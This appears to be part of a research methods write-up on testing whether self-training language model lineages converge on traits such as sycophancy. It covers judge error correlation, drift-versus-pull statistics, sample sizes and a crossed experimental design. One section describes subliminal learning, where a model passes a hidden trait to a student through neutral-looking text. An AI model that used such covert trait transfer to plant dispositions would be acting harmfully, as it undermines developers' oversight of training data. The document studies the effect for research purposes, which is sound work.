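An independent evaluator is useful only if it is also accurate. If one judge is wrong on 8% of comparisons between two answers, a second judge with the same error rate and an error correlation of 0.56 with the first repeats about 60% of the first judge's errors. A small open-weight judge that is wrong on 34% of comparisons, with an error correlation of 0.07, repeats only about 45% of them, but it also disagrees with about a third of the first judge's correct decisions. These error rates are close to those that Hossain and colleagues measured. When they added five small judges to six frontier judges, the group went from being equivalent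 to 1.9 independent judges to being equivalent to 3.8, but the accuracy of its majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

A better way to choose the second evaluator is to have people label a sample of the lineages' own text for the trait in question, then calculate how often each candidate repeats the first evaluator's errors. The sample should include late generations, where the writing may have become repetitive or garbled. The same calculation would show whether replacing a LLaMA evaluator with a Flan-T5 one, as Guo and colleagues did, removed the shared errors.

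An experimenter can test whether selection causes the convergence by giving each lineage a different evaluator. If the lineages still converge, selection may still be the cause, because different evaluators may score the same texts highly. Evaluators deliberately chosen to reward opposite qualities provide a stronger test, because the lineages can then converge only if something else outweighs the selection.

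### A shared ancestor

Lineages that start from the same base model share its weights, and therefore what it learned from its training data. Using different base models can remove this shared influence, but model names and developers do not always reveal how closely two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model for images and text and a related text-only Llama model gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one is based on the other. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. Experimenters can use the same measure to check whether two supposedly different base models are nearly identical.

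Shared ancestry may also affect what passes between lineages through text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that never mentions it. For example, a teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes comes to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, in models of the GPT-4.1 class and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in Gemma-3-4B-it. Vo and colleagues trained owl lineages whose teachers and students came from the same original model, and these passed on their preference in the same way.

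Filtering visible content may therefore fail to keep lineages apart. If a flattering lineage and a blunt one share a pool of neutral text, each could pick up some of the other's disposition even after a filter removes every flattering or blunt sentence. With separate pools, the same effect would help each lineage keep its own disposition and so raise the carry-over.

Experiments can also test whether convergence depends on a shared base model. If a trait passes through neutral text only when teacher and student share a base model, then lineages from one base model would converge when they exchanged neutral text, while lineages from different base models would not, even with the same pool and filter. If both groups converged equally, common ancestry could not be the reason.

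The training method needs a similar check. The title of the 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. If that is correct, lineages might exchange a hidden trait under LoRA but not when training adjusts all the weights. An experimenter who always used LoRA could mistake an effect of LoRA for a property of the models.

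Even a new base model changes only some of what lineages share. Two models with different initial weights may have learned from the same corpus, as Fehlauer and colleagues' models did. Models from different developers may number their tokens the same way, as SmolLM3-3B and StableLM-2-1.6B do, so that a shared random seed favors the same words in both. An experimenter choosing a second base model therefore has to check its training data and token numbering as well as its weights.

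## How many lineages and generations are needed

The number of lineages and generations needed depends on the claim being tested, how fast gaps close, how far apart the lineages start, how noisy the lineages and their scores are, what the lineages share, and how small a gap must be to count as closed. If the carry-over is 0.9, four lineages and ten generations can be enough to rule out drift. Showing that two groups of lineages have ended within 5 points of each other can take more than 100 lineages and 30 generations.

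The examples below use the minimal model, with starting scores 40 points apart and private shocks that have a standard deviation of 3 points.

### How long a gap takes to close

After t generations, a fraction a^t of a gap remains, so closing 90% of it takes ln(0.1) / ln(a) generations. With a = 0.84, the rate in Guo and colleagues' LLaMA-2 lineages, that is 14 generations. With a = 0.995, the lowest rate compatible with the persistence of bliss in Roe and colleagues' longer runs, it is 460.

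An experimenter can detect a pull before most of the gap has closed. Suppose that each pair of lineages has one member from each start. Under drift, the average gap stays at 40 points, while under a pull it shrinks to 40 × a^t. To have a 90% chance of detecting the pull and a 5% risk of mistaking drift for one, the experimenter needs about

((1.64 × SD under drift + 1.28 × SD under the pull) / (40 × (1 − a^t)))²

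pairs, where SD is the standard deviation of one pair's gap at generation t. After ten generations it is 13.4 points under drift and 9.1 points if a = 0.9.

| Carry-over | Generations to close 90% of a gap | Pairs needed to rule out drift in ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.97 | 76 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 102 |

The number of pairs needed grows with the square of the size of the shocks and falls with the square of the starting gap. Halving the gap to 20 points therefore requires about four times as many pairs.

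Running the experiment for more generations can increase the total amount of training, even when fewer pairs are needed. With a carry-over of 0.97, 13 pairs run for ten generations require 260 rounds of training, while 30 generations need only six or seven pairs but at least 360 rounds.

These figures assume that the experimenter already knows the size of the private shocks. Two pairs are far too few to estimate it, so the estimate has to come from a pilot experiment with several lineages per start.

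### Telling a slow pull from drift

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether prices or incomes return to a fixed level after a disturbance. They often have a panel, a set of series observed over the same periods, and these series often share shocks.

*A Simple Panel Unit Root Test* (Pesaran, 2005) starts from what is in effect the minimal model, but lets each series have its own carry-over, point of attraction and sensitivity to the shared shock. The test checks whether a series tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, using the average of all the series as a stand-in for the shared shock. This works even when a shock moves some series more than others, whereas subtracting one lineage's score from another's would then leave part of the shock behind.

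Pesaran simulated panels with carry-overs between 0.85 and 0.95 and strongly correlated shocks, then counted how often the test detected the pull. With no pull, it would report one about 5% of the time:

| Periods | Pull detected with 10 series | Pull detected with 100 series |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 6% |
| 20 | 12% | 19% |
| 30 | 19% | 38% |
| 50 | 38% | 96% |
| 100 | 96% | 100% |

At ten periods the test is almost useless, and using ten times as many series does not help. In the earlier calculation with a carry-over of 0.9, two pairs of lineages were enough. The results differ mainly because the simulated series had already run for about 50 periods before the observations began, so their starting points had little remaining effect. Their ordinary fluctuations provide much less information than a known gap of 40 points. The test also has to estimate a separate level and separate sensitivities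 for every series from only ten observations.

Rejecting drift does not establish a shared attractor. The alternative to drift in Pesaran's test is that at least some of the series return to a level, which may differ between series. Lineages that hover around 80 and 40 forever would fit this alternative, so the experimenter still has to compare the levels.

A result that fails to reject drift is just as ambiguous, because the experiment may have been too short. One remedy is to add a test whose null hypothesis is a pull rather than drift. *A Simple Panel Stationarity Test in the Presence of Cross-Sectional Dependence* provides one that handles shared shocks the same way as Pesaran's test. If neither test rejects its null hypothesis, there is too little data to decide between drift and a pull.

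Phillips and Sul (2007), in *Transition Modeling and Econometric Convergence Tests*, also make convergence the starting assumption. Their test measures how quickly the variance between series falls over time, relative to their average. In simulations with ten periods and 50 to 200 series, it wrongly rejected convergence in 25% to 56% of cases when convergence was real but very slow. Adding series made this error more common, while using 40 periods reduced it to between 7% and 11%. The test suits quantities that share a trend, such as incomes. Phillips and Sul consider its form less natural for series without one, so it is a poor fit for scores between 0 and 100.

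Phillips and Sul's warning that variance can fall without overall convergence does apply to lineages. Suppose four lineages start at 90, 60, 40 and 10 and end at 75, 75, 25 and 25. The standard deviation of their scores falls from 29 to 25 points, but the lineages have formed two groups that are 50 points apart. Phillips and Sul call such groups convergence clubs. To find them, they sort the series by their final values, look among the highest for a core group that passes the convergence test, and then add other series one at a time if the enlarged group still passes. With only a few lineages, a plot of the final scores is more useful than this procedure.

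### When every lineage reaches the same outcome

Suppose that n independent lineages from one start all become blunt. This doesn't rule out another outcome, because a rare one may simply not have occurred yet. If each lineage has a probability p of ending elsewhere, all n become blunt with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every lineage tested reaches the same endpoint, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of lineages that would end elsewhere is 45% for five lineages, 26% for ten and about 5% for 59. So even when five out of five agree, almost half of all lineages could still end elsewhere.

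The bound applies to each start separately. If five lineages from each of four starts all become blunt, the bound on the average over the four starts is 14%, but the bound for any one start is still 45%. Even 59 lineages that start from flattery cannot reveal a second basin that only pessimistic lineages can enter.

Small samples also make ordinary error margins unreliable. Guo and colleagues ran five lineages per condition and note that, at that sample size, their resampling-based 95% intervals contain the true value only about 81% to 83% of the time. They therefore relied mainly on Bayesian estimates.

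### When lineages share inputs

Lineages that share data or an evaluator are not independent. The average score of n such lineages is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between the final scores of any two lineages across repetitions of the whole experiment. The same formula applies to judges with correlated errors.

| Lineages | Effective number at r = 0.1 | Effective number at r = 0.5 |
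|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 59 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2 |

At r = 0.5, the effective number of lineages never exceeds 2, however many the experimenter adds. It can exceed 2 only if the experimenter varies what the lineages share. Suppose r is 0.5 because half of the variance comes from the data pool. Twelve lineages that share one pool count as 1.8 independent lineages. If they are divided equally among three pools, they count as 4.8, and if each has its own pool, they count as 12.

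Estimating r requires at least two pools, and preferably many more. A single shared pool moves all the lineages together, so its effect does not show up in the differences between them.

Pesaran gives an example of the effect of ignoring the correlation. If prices even out between countries, exchange rates adjusted for prices should return to a fixed level. In quarterly data for 17 countries from 1974 to 1998, a test that assumed independent series rejected drift in three of four versions. But the shocks had an average correlation of about 0.6, at which 17 series carry only as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Pesaran's own test, which allowed for the correlation, did not reject drift in any of the four.

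A shared pool gives a more precise estimate of whether the gap closes, because the effects common to all its lineages cancel out of the gap, but a less precise estimate of where the lineages gather. An experimenter who wants to know both needs several pools, each with lineages from every start.

### Regression to the mean

Measurement error can make lineages seem to converge when nothing is pulling them together. Suppose that the true starting scores of a set of lineages have a standard deviation of 20 points and that measurement error adds a standard deviation of 10. The reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, is

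20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

A lineage that scores 20 points above average at the start probably had some luck, and its true score is on average only 16 points above. If the lineage never changes, a new measurement will also be about 16 points above average. A line fitted to final scores against initial scores will then have a slope of 0.8, although the carry-over is 1. The slope measure that Perez and colleagues used would give an attractor strength of 0.2. If the measurements are ten generations apart, the slope implies a carry-over of 0.978 per generation.

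Friedman (1992) describes an early example of this mistake in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*. Horace Secrist had claimed in a book that businesses were converging in size. He grouped the businesses by their values in the first year and found that the groups' averages moved closer together. In a 1933 review, the statistician Harold Hotelling pointed out that the averages would have moved apart if Secrist had grouped them by their values in the last year.

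Friedman found the same mistake in research on the productivity of 16 industrialised countries. Countries with low productivity in 1950 had grown faster by 1979, which seemed to show convergence. When Friedman plotted growth against productivity in 1979 instead, Japan and the United States still fitted the claim, but the other countries showed no significant relation. Friedman still accepted that the countries had converged, because the variation between them had fallen.

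Hotelling regarded a steady fall in the variance among individual businesses as the real test of convergence. Friedman adds a qualification from the economist Moses Abramovitz, that measurement error must stay the same over time. Suppose the true standard deviation between lineages stays at 20 points, but the standard deviation of the measurement error falls from 10 points to 5 because later texts are more uniform and easier to score. The variance of the measured scores then falls by 15%, even though the lineages differ as much as before.

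Slope and variance also measure different things. *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis* (Quah, 1993) shows that a slope of either sign between initial income and later growth is compatible with a distribution of incomes that never changes. Similarly, when lineages have settled around an attractor with a carry-over of 0.9 per generation, high scores tend to fall and low scores tend to rise, and only 35% of a lineage's deviation from the average carries over to the tenth generation. The spread stays the same because private shocks create new differences as fast as the old ones fade. In economics, this pattern would mean that countries are not becoming more alike, but in self-training it would still be evidence of an attractor, because the effect of each lineage's starting point fades.

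If the measurement errors at the start and end are independent, the expected slope is a^t multiplied by the reliability of the starting scores. To correct the slope, the experimenter can score each starting model on two separate sets of questions, estimate the reliability from the correlation between the two sets of scores, and divide the slope by that estimate. Averaging four sets of questions instead of using one would raise a reliability of 0.8 to 0.94.

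A simpler solution is to group the lineages by the disposition the experimenter tried to give them and compare the groups' averages. Measurement errors then average out within each group. However, the problem returns if the experimenter trains many starting models and keeps only those with extreme scores. The experimenter should then measure the selected models again with new questions and use that measurement as generation 0.

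### Showing that a gap has closed

A non-significant difference between two groups does not show that they have converged. Suppose two groups of five lineages start 40 points apart and end with averages 8 points apart, with a final standard deviation of 6.5 points within each group. The 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from about −1.5 to 17.5 points, so the difference is not significant, but more than 40% of the original gap could remain. With fewer lineages, the interval would be wider and a non-significant result would be easier to obtain.

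Before the experiment, the experimenter should set an equivalence margin, which is the largest gap that still counts as closed. To claim convergence with a 5% risk of error, the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie within the margin, for example between −5 and 5 points.

Meeting this standard takes many more lineages than ruling out drift. With a carry-over of 0.9, the average gap after 30 generations is 1.7 points, and lineages from the same start have a standard deviation of 6.9 points. For an 80% chance of success, the experimenter would need:

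| Generations | Margin | Lineages per start |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 points | 54 |
| 40 | 5 points | 35 |
| 30 | 10 points | 10 |

Here, extending each lineage from 30 to 40 generations with a margin of 5 points reduces the training rounds per start from 1,620 to 1,400, because the remaining gap takes up less of the margin. After ten generations, the average gap is still 14 points, so adding lineages would just confirm that the gap exceeds either margin.

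The margin should depend on what the difference means in practice. A margin of 5 points would make sense if users notice a difference of 10 but not one of 5. The margin should not depend on the results, since an experimenter who sees a gap of 7 points could otherwise choose a margin of 12.

### Comparing the spread between and within lineages

Gelman and Rubin's comparison of several simulation runs can help an experimenter judge whether lineages have settled. Let W be the average variance within runs and V the variance of the runs' averages. For runs of n steps, a basic form of their ratio is

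√(((n − 1) / n × W + V) / W)

A ratio close to 1 means the runs cover about the same range. If W is 25 and V is 100, long runs give a ratio of about 2.2, so the runs differ from each other much more than each one varies over time.

Statisticians have since improved the method by splitting each run in half and treating the halves as separate runs, so a run that is still rising or falling increases the ratio. They also convert the values to ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, and check separately whether the runs have similar spreads. Without this check, a run that stays near 50 and one that swings between 20 and 80 could appear to agree.

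The ratio is too strict for short self-training experiments. With a carry-over of 0.9, neighbouring generations are so similar that ten consecutive generations show on average only about 30% of a lineage's long-run variance. The ratio would then be about 1.8 even if all the lineages had fully settled around the same attractor.

The comparison with replicates that Travisano and colleagues used suits short experiments better. It compares lineages at the same generation, so it doesn't require each lineage to cover its whole range during the experiment.

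### A crossed design with 72 lineages

The following design is a construction from these methods, not a published experiment. It combines four starting dispositions, three data pools and three evaluators in every possible way, with two replicates of each combination:

4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 lineages

The starting dispositions could be flattering, optimistic, pessimistic and blunt. Every model comes from the same base model, and the experimenter scores every lineage on every trait. Each data pool consists of prompts and human-written text, and no lineage reads another's output. The three evaluators select training data, while a fourth, which the experimenter has checked against human labels, only measures the results. Each lineage has its own random seeds.

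If a pilot experiment suggests a carry-over of 0.9, most of the starting gap should close within 30 generations, which amounts to 2,160 rounds of training.

The experimenter averages the final scores by starting disposition, by pool and by evaluator, then subtracts the variance expected by chance from the variance of each set of averages. If the variance among replicates is 47, the variance expected by chance is 47/18, or about 2.6, for the starting dispositions, which have 18 lineages each, and 47/24, or about 2.0, for the pools and evaluators, which have 24 each.

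Suppose that the four starting dispositions initially score 80, 60, 40 and 20 on sycophancy and that the final scores are as follows:

| Factor | Final averages | Variance of the averages | Expected from chance | Estimated effect | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting disposition | 52, 51, 49, 48 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 | Under 1% |
| Data pool | 54, 50, 46 | 16 | 2.0 | 14 | 6% |
| Evaluator | 65, 47, 38 | 189 | 2.0 | 187 | 75% |
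| Replicates | | | | 47 | 19% |

In this example, the starting dispositions have almost no remaining effect on where the lineages end up, and the evaluator has the largest effect. An experimenter who had used only the first evaluator would have seen lineages from four starts gather around 65 and might have mistaken this for a preference of the model.

The simple subtraction assumes that the factors do not interact. To check this, the experimenter also compares the starting dispositions separately under each evaluator and in each pool. If flattering lineages stay flattering under one evaluator but not under the others, the overall averages will not show it. The separate comparisons are less precise because each combination of disposition and evaluator has only six lineages.

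The main patterns suggest different explanations:

| Pattern in the final scores | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All groups agree | A pull from the learner, the base model or something else that every lineage shares |
| Starting dispositions agree, evaluators differ | Selection determines the end point |
| Starting dispositions agree, pools differ | The data determine the end point |
| Starting dispositions differ in every pool and under every evaluator | Slow convergence, no pull or separate basins |
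| Starting dispositions differ only under some evaluators or in some pools | The pull depends on the evaluator or the data |
| Replicates of one combination form two groups | Chance decides between two basins, or lineages switch between two states |

The design can support only a fairly wide equivalence margin. If the starting dispositions have no remaining effect, a comparison between two of them has a 38% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points and about a 99% chance within 10. In the example, the largest difference is 4 points, with a 90% interval from about 0 to 8, which is enough to show equivalence within 10 points but not within 5. Four replicates per combination, or 144 lineages, would raise the chance of showing equivalence within 5 points to 85%.

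### What three evaluators cannot settle

The 24 lineages under each evaluator give a precise estimate of where they end up, but three evaluators provide little evidence about evaluators in general. In the example, the estimated standard deviation between evaluators is about 14 points. If evaluators' effects follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 7 to 86 points. Adding more lineages under the same three evaluators would barely narrow that interval. The same limit applies to the three data pools.

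Agreement across evaluators is no more conclusive. Even if the three evaluators are an independent random sample and lineages under all of them end in the same place, the upper bound on the chance that another evaluator would lead elsewhere is 63%. Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, and at that correlation three evaluators provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. All three may prefer the same polite, moderately agreeable style and pull every lineage towards it, which would look just like an attractor of the learner.

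Evaluators with opposite preferences would give a stronger test than three popular models. One could reward flattery, another could reward bluntness, and a random filter that discards the same amount of text could replace the third. The randomly filtered lineages would then show where self-training leads without selection for any preference.

All 72 lineages share one base model, so the design also can't show whether the end point depends on that model. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would test this, but would require another 72 lineages. Even if the end point stayed the same, the evidence would come from only two base models.

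### Three interventions

Interventions on lineages that are already running can separate explanations that the final scores leave open.

The experimenter copies a lineage that has stopped changing and pushes the copy 20 points away from where it settled, while the original continues undisturbed. In a continued loop, this takes a short round of training on text with the opposite disposition. In a restarted loop, the experimenter has to alter the text passed to the next generation, because the loop discards the weights. Both lineages then receive the same data and evaluator but different random seeds.

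If there is an attractor with a carry-over of 0.9, the average gap between the copy and the original should fall from 20 points to about 7 in ten generations. Under drift, it should stay near 20. Ruling out drift takes about seven such pairs, or two if the starting gap is 40 points. If the copy settles at a third score, it has probably entered another basin. The intervention also gives an estimate of the pull near the end point, where it may be stronger or weaker than at the start.

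After generation 30, one replicate of each combination switches to a different evaluator and the other keeps its old one, giving 36 switched lineages and 36 controls. In the example, lineages that move from the first evaluator to the third should fall from an average of 65 towards 38. With a carry-over of 0.9, they would reach about 47 after ten generations. Lineages that make the opposite switch should rise.

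A lineage may stay put after the switch even if the evaluator matters, because earlier selection may have removed every blunt answer the new evaluator could have chosen. The experimenter can test this by adding a few blunt answers to the candidates. If the lineage then begins to move, it had stayed put because it lacked alternatives rather than because of a pull toward an attractor.

**Staggering shared data.** Suppose a pool supplies a new batch of text in each of 30 generations. One group of lineages receives batches 1 to 30 in order. Another receives batches 6 to 30, then batches 1 to 5. Both groups receive the same text overall, but the second receives each batch from 6 to 30 five generations earlier.

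If batch 12 makes models blunter, sycophancy will fall when each group trains on it, which is generation 12 for the first group and generation 7 for the second. A fall in the same generation in both groups must have another cause, such as the evaluator or the number of training rounds. The experimenter can stagger shared random seeds in the same way. Staggered groups receive the same shocks at different times, so the shocks do not cancel in a comparison between groups. Each group therefore needs lineages from opposite starts to let the experimenter measure the gap between lineages that received the same batches at the same time.
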